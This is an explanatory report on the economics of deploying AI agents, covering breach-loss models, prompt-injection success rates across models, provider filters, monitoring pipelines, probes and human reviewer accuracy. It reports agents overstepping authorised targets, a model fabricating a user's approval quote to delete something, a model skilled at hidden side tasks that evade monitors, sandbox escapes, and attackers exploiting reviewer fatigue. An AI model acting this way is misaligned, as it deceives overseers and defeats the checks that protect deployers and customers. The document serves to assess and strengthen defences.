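| α | How widely the company deploys AI |
| d | Spending on security, such as monitoring and incident response |
| θ | How capable the AI is |
| μ | How ready the organisation is to make use of it |
| λ | How much damage a breach does, given the company's access limits and containment |

The company's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the value of the AI's work, and the second is the cost of reorganising around it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss from breaches, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. That probability rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The last term is the cost of security.

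For a given level of deployment, the best security spending follows from the same rule as before. The expected loss is λθα²/(α + d), and the next dollar of security removes λθα²/(α + d)² of it. Setting this equal to one gives α + d = α√(λθ), and so

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent on security for the AI removes no more than a dollar of loss, so the company spends nothing. Otherwise, its security spending grows in proportion to deployment. If λθ = 4, it spends one unit on security for each unit of deployment, and the probability of a breach is one half. The formula is the Gordon–Loeb solution for the first family of curves with β = 1, where the system has a vulnerability of 100% and wider deployment makes each dollar of protection less productive.

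Security spending and the remaining losses together cost the company α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the value of the AI's work gives the best level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A more capable model raises θ, which makes the AI's work more valuable and its breaches more damaging. When θ is below λ, the damage grows faster than the value, so the company should deploy less as θ rises. Once θ exceeds λ, it should deploy more as θ rises. If λθ is 1 or less, the formula becomes α* = μ + θ(1 − λ), and greater capability reduces deployment whenever λ is above 1. A company with λ of 1 or less never has a reason to deploy a better model less widely.

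Choi illustrates this with industry breach costs from IBM's 2024 report, setting λ = 1 for the average across industries and μ = 2. The table shows the best deployment level as capability rises.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, λ = 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Healthcare, λ = 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

A company may even turn down a better model. In the financial services example, where λ = 1.25, moving from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2 lowers the company's profit from 1.76 to 1.69. Improvements beyond θ = 2 would raise profit, but the first gains would only recover what the company had lost. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. Competition could push companies to upgrade anyway.

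The example shows only that the reversal can happen without anyone making a mistake, not that hospitals should avoid better models. The turning point falls where it does because Choi set the average industry to 1, and no dataset measures how much authority companies give to models of different capability.

### Limiting access instead of spending more on defence

In the healthcare example at θ = 2, the company deploys one unit of AI, spends one unit on security and makes a profit of 0.5. If it doubled its security spending without changing its deployment, its expected loss would fall from 2 to 1.33, so it would pay 1 to save 0.67. If it instead halved λ by separating its databases and cutting the agent's permissions, its best level of deployment would rise to 2.17, its security spending would fall to 0.90 and its profit would rise to 2.36, before the cost of those changes. The changes would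 be worth making if they cost less than 1.86, which is nearly twice the original security budget.

Defensive spending has diminishing returns by this point because the company has already bought all the defence that pays for itself. Lower damage makes each unit of deployment cheaper to protect and lets the company use more AI. Companies may still leave some excess access in place. Choi assumes that each further cut in λ costs more than the last, because staff have to reorganise systems and work around the new limits, so further cuts eventually stop being worthwhile.

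Gordon and Loeb mention this option in a footnote, where they note that a company can reduce the threat to its information by letting fewer employees see it, but their main analysis holds the threat fixed. A company can still use their curve to estimate what a restriction is worth. Suppose that $400,000 of the retailer's $1,000,000 expected loss comes from the agent opening other customers' records, and that limiting it to the current customer's record would eliminate this loss. The retailer would then need to spend only $145,000 on other protection and would expect to lose $245,000, so its total cost would fall from $532,000 to $390,000.

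The restriction is therefore worth about $143,000 a year, much less than the $400,000 loss, because the retailer's other safeguards would have removed most of that loss anyway. But adding $143,000 to the best defensive budget would remove only $98,000 of loss.

The cost of restricting an agent includes the work it can no longer do. Choi's equations omit this cost, since a lower λ reduces the damage without making the AI any less useful. Omitting it is reasonable when the agent never needed the access, and Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations said they give agents more privileges than necessary. It is less reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, because removing its power to issue them prevents false refunds but leaves employees to process the real ones.

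The finding that better models can reduce deployment also assumes that companies give more capable models more authority. Choi states this assumption and says that the surveys do not establish it. It is plausible where a company upgrades its model to hand over larger tasks, such as changing orders instead of only answering questions about them.

Choi also tests weaker versions of the link by making damage proportional to θ^γ instead of θ. With γ = 1, the healthcare company should reduce deployment as capability rises until θ reaches 2; with γ = 0.5, only until θ reaches about 0.63. With γ = 0, capability brings no extra authority and the effect disappears. This last case applies to a retailer that installs a better model but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so in Choi's model the retailer has no reason to use the agent less.

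## What does paying for a safer model buy?

For $200,000, the safer model would reduce the retailer's expected loss by $600,000 by cutting the failure rate, p, from 10% to 4%. The failure rates of models on sale differ by at least that much on some tests. But a model that does well on one kind of failure may do badly on another, and more expensive models don't reliably fail less often.

### How far models differ

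The best comparison across companies concerns prompt injection. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. In one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on this benchmark as 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The best result from another company was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The conditions were not identical, because Anthropic's models ran with their standard filters but no special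 protection against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had such protection.

A model's failure rate can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's figures. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside material, so its failure rate was almost 300 times as high on hidden attacks. The retailer therefore can't use one value of p for both its chat and its customers' uploaded documents.

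Anthropic also tested its own models in three settings. Sonnet is the cheapest, followed by Opus and then Fable. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded when the models had no added protection.

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.30% | 2.68% | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 19.47% | 90.93% | 86.87% | 56.87% |
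| Operating a computer | 14 × 200 | 2.25% | 0.18% | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 110 × 10 | 0.28% | 2.09% | 6.04% | 2.64% |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in three rows, but in the computer tests its rate is about 30 times that of Fable 5.1. Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the attacker in the coding and computer tests, because Gray Swan optimised that attacker on the same scenarios it used for testing.

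The ranking changes again when users openly ask for something harmful. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each. Opus 5 complied with 16% of them, compared with 9% to 10% for Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 (Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser filters). On 112 malicious computer tasks, Opus 5 did best, complying with 6%, compared with 14% to 15% for the other three. A newer model isn't always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resists prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, but refused malicious agent requests at the lowest rate of the models tested.

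Models are harder to compare on invented facts, because a model can avoid inventing them by declining to answer. When answering from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is about the same. A deployer may still prefer the more cautious model. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions about store policy, one model gets 700 right and 100 wrong and passes 200 to staff, while another gets 760 right and 160 wrong and passes on 80. Both have a net score of 600. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a handover costs $5, the cautious model's wrong answers and handovers cost $11,000 and the other model's cost $16,400.

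The largest reported improvement is in how often agents take unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But a model that passes 100 out of 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

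Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. The rate of under 0.01% covers all responses, most of which contain no hazard, so it corresponds to h × p in the loss equation and is weak evidence about p alone.

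### Are more expensive models safer?

Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Version 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this is still twice the price of Opus.

Suppose each of the retailer's million conversations uses 25,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. Fable 5.2 would then cost $0.40 per conversation, or $400,000 a year, and a model at half the price would cost $200,000. The $200,000 difference equals what the retailer would pay for its safer model. The actual gap could be smaller, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens when Fable 5.2 rereads stored input, such as the agent's standing instructions.

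The tests give little reason to expect more expensive models to be safer. In coding and browsing, Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than both of the more expensive Anthropic models tested. The most robust model from any other company was from Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses an earlier competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. It similarly finds minimal correlation between an agent's robustness and its model's capability, size or computing budget.

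More capable models do better on some other measures. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as less aligned, meaning less reliable in acting as its developers intend, than recent Opus and Mythos models. However, Mythos 5.1, the most expensive of these models, showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5. Prices also fall as models improve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor and escapes from its test environment less often.

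Better instructions can reduce p more than a different model would. Anthropic tested long conversations about suicide and self-harm with and without the standing instructions it uses in its chat product.

| Appropriate responses | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | 63% | 69% | 58% | 60% |
| With instructions | 90% | 90% | 100% | 94% |

Without instructions, the models' scores were too close to rank, given margins of error of 9 to 14 points. The instructions improved every model's score by more than 20 points. A deployer can write its own instructions for the price of some staff time and a few extra tokens per conversation, although Anthropic had the advantage of knowing which weaknesses to address.

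There is much less evidence about models with downloadable weights, the files a company needs to run a model on its own computers. Gray Swan's benchmark includes Qwen 3.8 from Alibaba, which releases the weights of many of its Qwen models. Qwen 3.8 was less robust than the Claude models, and attackers had a success rate of at least 9.2% over 15 attempts. The true gap may be larger, because Gray Swan left Qwen 3.8 out of the computer tests, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. One model is too little evidence to tell whether downloadable models are less safe in general.

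A deployer can't put any of these rates directly into its loss equation, because they measure deliberate attacks and harmful requests, while many of the retailer's hazards are accidents. The best score is also the one most likely to overstate a model's safety.

### What comes with the model

A deployer that rents a model also gets the provider's filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

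When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. The failure rate that the deployer experiences is then a mixture:

p = f × p(older model) + (1 − f) × p(Fable)

where f is the share of hazards that go to the older model. In the coding tests with the weaker attacker, f was 95%. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable answered itself, which gives a combined rate of about 9.3%. A filter meant to prevent misuse had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, because the filter could have passed on the more dangerous attacks. In Gray Swan's general benchmark, f was only 23% and the two models failed about equally often.

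An online clothes shop would rarely trigger these filters, but a pharmacy might. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to an older model.

Anthropic also checks material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. With this check and a second filter on the agent's actions, no browsing attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs these checks in many of its own products, so a company that builds a separate agent would need to find out whether it gets them too.

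A model's contract terms can rule it out regardless of its failure rate. According to thezvi, customers have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. A hospital or law firm might be unable to accept that. A deployer that downloads a model can keep all its data in-house and read the model's internal activity, which some monitors require and rented models seldom allow. But it also has to provide its own computers and filters.

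Access to a rented model can also end suddenly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later after a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), the model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique behind the directive in over 99% of cases. A retailer that had moved its agent to Fable 5 at launch would have needed a substitute for almost three weeks.

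### Switching costs and silent updates

A company that changes models has to revise its instructions, repeat its tests and readjust its monitors. Anthropic rewrote the formatting rules in its chat instructions between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Breunig (2026) compares the two sets in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and concludes that instructions have to be adjusted to each model's quirks. Anthropic also advises, as quoted by thezvi, that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable.

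If all this work costs the retailer $150,000, the safer model still leaves it $250,000 better off in the first year, after the $200,000 in extra fees. But Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. If the retailer moved to a new version every two months, it would spend $900,000 a year on switching, which is more than the safer model saves.

A customer can skip some versions. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), so a customer can keep it for at least a year. But an older version can cost more to run. At the token use assumed above, Fable 5.1 costs $500,000 a year and Fable 5.2 costs $400,000. Moving would save $100,000 a year, so the customer would recover the $150,000 cost of the work in the second year.

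A silent update changes a model's behaviour, or the filters around it, without the deployer's knowledge. If such an update raised the retailer's failure rate from 4% back to 10%, expected losses would rise by $50,000 a month while the retailer kept paying for a safer model. Staying on the same model version may not prevent this, because the provider can change its filters separately.

Providers can also limit a model in ways that users don't see. The original Fable 5 system card, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, describes safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic later changed them so that such requests go to an Opus model. The retailer would never have noticed these safeguards, but an undisclosed change to how a model handles refunds or personal data could affect the retailer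 directly. A downloaded model stays the same until the deployer replaces it.

Abbas and colleagues propose running a fixed set of requests through each new version of a system and measuring

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome is a type of action, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D shows which requests to inspect but not whether the system has become more dangerous. If an update corrects the outcome on 6% of requests and spoils it on another 6%, D is 12% even though the number of errors has not changed. D can also miss serious failures. An agent that used to give customers their own address and now gives them someone else's has answered both times, so D is zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend checking the content of the answers as well.

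### Matching the model to the task

The same paper gives a rule for choosing between whole systems, which can combine several models, checks and human reviewers. Risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, or RADE, is

RADE = U − λC

U is the value of the requests that the system completes correctly. C is the system's expected cost, including failures that have a dollar value. λ converts costs into the same units as value, and equals 1 when both are in dollars. Before comparing scores, the deployer rejects any system that exceeds a limit on severe failures, response time, exposure of private data or computing power, however high its score.

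Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost rewards systems that do little but do it cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request has a ratio of 20, while one that answers 90% correctly at $0.10 per request has a ratio of 9. But the first system nets $0.19 per request and the second nets $0.80.

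The paper describes five settings in which this rule leads to different systems:

| Setting | Main constraint | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Cost and up-to-date sources | Cheap model for routine work, with money spent on checking facts |
| Company running AI on its own computers | Privacy and hardware | Smaller local model with a narrow task |
| High-volume customer support | Unauthorised actions | Separate check before any action |
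| Offline medical assistant | Severe errors and outdated evidence | Narrow scope and frequent referral to a clinician |
| General office work | Varied tasks and changing models | Different models for different requests, with tests after every update |

Abbas and colleagues have not tested RADE on data, and they describe the five settings as illustrative, so there is no evidence yet that companies using the rule choose better systems. The rule also depends on failure probabilities that few deployers know.

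The rule suggests an option missing from the retailer's two offers, which is to use the safer model only for risky conversations. Suppose a sorting program sends the safer model 10% of conversations, and these contain 900 of the 1,000 hazards. The safer model fails in 36 of those and the current model fails in 10 of the other 100, so there are 46 failures instead of 100. The retailer avoids $540,000 of loss. If the extra fees depend only on use, it pays $20,000 instead of $200,000, plus the cost of the sorting program.

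Abbas and colleagues warn that a sorter can look accurate on average and still send the most dangerous cases to the cheap model. An attacker could also word a request so that it goes there. Anthropic's filters are in effect a sorter, and in the coding tests they sent most of the attacks to the model that failed more often.

### A safer model behind a monitor

The value of a safer model also depends on what the deployer already has. The annual saving is

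h × (old p − new p) × (1 − c) × H

which for the retailer is $600,000 × (1 − c).

| Monitor's catch rate, c | Loss with current model | Loss with safer model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

If a monitor already catches 80% of failures, the safer model saves only $120,000 and is no longer worth its $200,000 cost. It breaks even when the monitor catches two-thirds of failures.

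This calculation uses one catch rate for both models, but a check can catch a much larger share of attacks on one model than on another. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's check for hidden instructions cut the attacker's success rate by 80% for Opus 5, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but by only 19% for Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Sonnet 5 was by far the safest model without the check, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate with it, at 12.80%.

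A more capable model could also be harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it considers weak evidence of such a problem. If the retailer's monitor caught only 50% of the safer model's failures instead of 80%, 20 of the 40 would get through, as many as with the current model. The extra $200,000 would then not reduce harm.

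## What does monitoring catch, and what does it cost?

The retailer's monitor would cost $250,000 a year and stop 80 of the agent's 100 failures. To stop them, it has to record what the agent does, pick out the few conversations that look wrong, and intervene before any harm happens. The catch rate, c, depends on all three steps.

### The steps of a monitoring system

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in unusual detail a monitoring system in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users for permission before it ran a command. In "auto mode", a monitor makes most of those decisions instead.

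To monitor its agent, the retailer would first log customers' messages, the agent's replies and every action the agent takes, such as opening a record or issuing a refund. The monitor needs only part of this log. Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It skips the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, and the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Detection got worse when Anthropic included this material. When the monitor read only the agent's actions, it blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

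Simple rules then let low-risk actions through unchecked. Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can undo the edits. The retailer would need different rules, since opening a customer's record also changes nothing but could be the first step in a leak.

The remaining actions go through two checks. A cheap one screens every action, and a more expensive one looks only at those the first flags. Anthropic's first check gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second uses the same model but has it reason through the case.

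Claude Code blocks a dangerous action before it runs and gives the agent the reason. The agent usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to a person. The retailer's agent may have no other way to answer a customer, so the retailer plans for staff to review flagged conversations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools and reverse its actions.

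### Ten thousand flags for eighty failures

Suppose the retailer's monitor flags 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other conversations. In a year, it flags

100 × 0.80 = 80 failures

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless conversations

or about 10,080 in total. Only one flag in 126 is real. This is the base-rate problem: when failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones. At $5 per review, checking all the flags costs about $50,000, a fifth of the monitor's $250,000.

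The reviews are still good value. Each flag has a 0.8% chance of being a $10,000 failure, so a $5 review prevents $79 of harm on average if the reviewer always judges correctly. If a failure cost less than $630, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

| False alarm rate | Conversations flagged | Share that are real | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,080 | 7.4% | $5,400 |
| 1% | 10,080 | 0.8% | $50,400 |
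| 5% | 50,075 | 0.16% | $250,000 |
| 10% | 100,070 | 0.08% | $500,000 |

A second check can pay for itself by reducing the number of flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' real actions and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The first check alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. With both checks, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% but the miss rate rose to 17%. At those rates, the retailer would get these results:

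| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Cost of human review | $425,000 | $20,400 |

The second check would let through ten more failures, costing about $104,000, and save $405,000 in review costs. But the 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

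False alarms are also more common on some conversations than others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks. The model wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests and 14% of harmless ones that resembled attacks. At these rates, the retailer would get about 3,000 false alarms a year from its 999,000 ordinary conversations and 126 from the 900 hazards its agent handles correctly. It would therefore save more by reducing false alarms on ordinary conversations.

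### Alerts that nobody acts on in time

A flag prevents harm only if a reviewer recognises the problem and acts before the damage is done. When people make the final decision,

c = share flagged × share recognised × share stopped in time

If the monitor flags 80% of failures, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged failures and act in time on half of the ones they recognise, c is 36%.

The time available to respond can be short. PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to spread beyond the first computer they broke into (cited in Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026, *From Hype to ROI*).

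Fast review is expensive because the company pays analysts to wait for flags as well as to review them. Casoria and colleagues put the cost of a junior security analyst in the United States at $59.40 an hour, including benefits, so $5 pays for about five minutes. The retailer's 10,080 reviews would take about 850 hours a year. But customers write at all hours, and keeping one analyst on duty around the clock would take 8,760 hours a year and cost about $520,000. The retailer could avoid most of this cost if reviewers did other work between flags.

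The company could also hold each flagged reply until someone has reviewed it. Then even a slow review prevents the harm, but about 10,000 customers a year wait for an answer because of a false alarm. A retailer could reasonably hold flagged replies about refunds or personal data while letting answers about opening hours go out immediately.

### Choosing which cases get the expensive check

Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first can double the cost of running the system, according to Kramár and colleagues. A probe can do a first check with far less computation. It is a small program that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For one 27-billion-parameter model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate checking model with only a billion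 parameters needs about two billion.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the language model only when the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probe the researchers chose for further tests missed 9% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks, but 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

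An unsure probe is not always a good reason to pay for a second opinion, because the second model may be wrong too. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, propose predicting whether the second opinion would help. They call the expensive model the expert and define the value of consulting it as

v = P(expert) − P(probe)

where each P is the probability that the expert or the probe gives to the correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answer for a live conversation, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the model's activations. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, λ, the expert's score replaces the first probe's.

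Two of their test cases show the difference. In the first, the probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but it was unsure enough that the older method would have called the expert. The expert's rating was wrong, so the value of that call was −0.95. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe confidently rated the request as low-stakes. The older method would have accepted this rating, but the expert would have corrected it, so the call was worth +1.00. The new method correctly called the expert only in the second case.

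The deployer sets λ using a sample of past cases. It can choose either of two guarantees:

- **Budget:** the expert sees no more than a set share of cases.
- **Performance:** the system's accuracy stays above a set minimum.

Each guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level. At 90%, for example, at most one calibration sample in ten would produce a threshold that breaks the limit. The method tests possible thresholds one at a time and stops at the first that it cannot show to be within the limit. It then chooses among the thresholds that passed, picking the most accurate under a budget guarantee or the one with the fewest expert calls under a performance guarantee. Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration sample, so they could fail if an attacker changes tactics.

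Pona and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of online conversations, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and AI tool use. They used 1,380 examples for development and 1,586 for testing. The probes read the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The strong expert was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the weak expert was the same Llama model.

When at most 35% of cases could be sent to an expert, the new method was more accurate than the older one by 2.8 percentage points with the strong expert and 6.6 points with the weak one. It also stopped sending cases to the weak expert when doing so would no longer help, sending only about 35% of cases when the limit was 80%.

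The guarantees held in repeated tests. With a 30% budget and 90% confidence, the full method exceeded the budget in 3% to 4% of 500 trials. With a minimum accuracy of 80%, it fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler method that picked thresholds without the statistical test. However, the full method found no acceptable threshold in 34% of trials. When it did find one, it consulted the expert on an average of 45% of cases, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

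The performance guarantee would be of little use to the retailer. Half the test cases were high-stakes, but only one in 10,000 of the retailer's conversations is a failure, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. The method's average accuracy in the trials was about 82%. If it misjudged the retailer's harmless conversations at the same rate, it would raise about 177,000 false alarms a year. The budget guarantee is more useful, because the retailer can count expert calls without knowing which conversations were failures.

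As tested, Calibrate-Then-Delegate also needs the model's activations, so it suits deployers that run downloaded models better than it suits the retailer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tests a partial substitute, which is to run a conversation's text through a downloaded model and probe that model instead. This can work, but the deployer also has to pay to run a second model, so the probe is no longer almost free.

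The retailer could also use a classifier that reads only text, as in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025). It could apply the same kind of calibration to that classifier's scores, although Pona and colleagues tested only probes. Google runs probes on Gemini itself, but these monitor for misuse such as cyberattacks and wouldn't detect an order history going to the wrong customer.

### How accurate are human reviewers?

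Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of reviewers, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

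Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they may pay more attention when a decision is rarer and more substantial.

The retailer's reviewers would see only flagged conversations, so they would probably do better than the testers. If they recognised only 13.6% of the failures, the monitor would stop 11 failures a year, and the retailer would spend $250,000 to prevent $109,000 of harm.

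Better tools don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operated a computer. People who used the standard record of the agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

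An automatic checker can find more problems than a person simply because it flags so much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for scenes in AI-generated advertisements that showed the product incorrectly. One reviewer working without AI marked 38% of the scenes that a majority of the other reviewers marked, and an AI judge flagged 96% of them. But the judge flagged 70% of all scenes, and the reviewers in that majority had seen the judge's findings before deciding, which made them more likely to agree with it.

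Few studies have measured how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research is either theory or controlled experiments on artificial tasks.

Sending reviewers more cases can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges a certain number of requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. A monitor chooses which of 125 mostly difficult actions to send to the reviewer.

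| Requests handled before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption about fatigue, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, when Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes.

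The retailer's reviewers would get 28 flags a day but see a real failure only about once every four or five days, so someone who approved everything would be right 99.2% of the time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends secretly adding known failures to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload. If the queue exceeds that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers.

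### Staff time for checking and redoing work

The retailer could give its reviewers an AI assistant that investigates each flag and drafts a conclusion. Casoria and colleagues model this choice for security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' computer systems for attacks. The centre in their example receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst. A minor alert takes ten minutes and costs about $10 in staff time. If each review at the retailer cost the same, its annual bill would be about $106,000 instead of $50,000.

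A correct answer from the assistant reduces the time an analyst spends on a task, although the analyst still has to check it. After a wrong answer, the analyst has to do the whole task again. The average time, as a share of the time the task takes without AI, is

E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

where E is the assistant's accuracy, η is the share of the usual time needed when its answer is right, and β is the time lost on a wrong answer before the analyst starts again. Casoria and colleagues set both η and β to 0.75, which simplifies the formula to 1.75 − E. An assistant that is less than 75% accurate therefore costs more staff time than it saves.

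| Assistant | Accuracy | Staff time compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, high accuracy | 92% | 83% |
| Rented, medium accuracy | 87% | 88% |
| Rented, low accuracy | 58% | 117% |
| Self-hosted, high accuracy | 88% | 87% |
| Self-hosted, medium accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Self-hosted, low accuracy | 45% | 130% |

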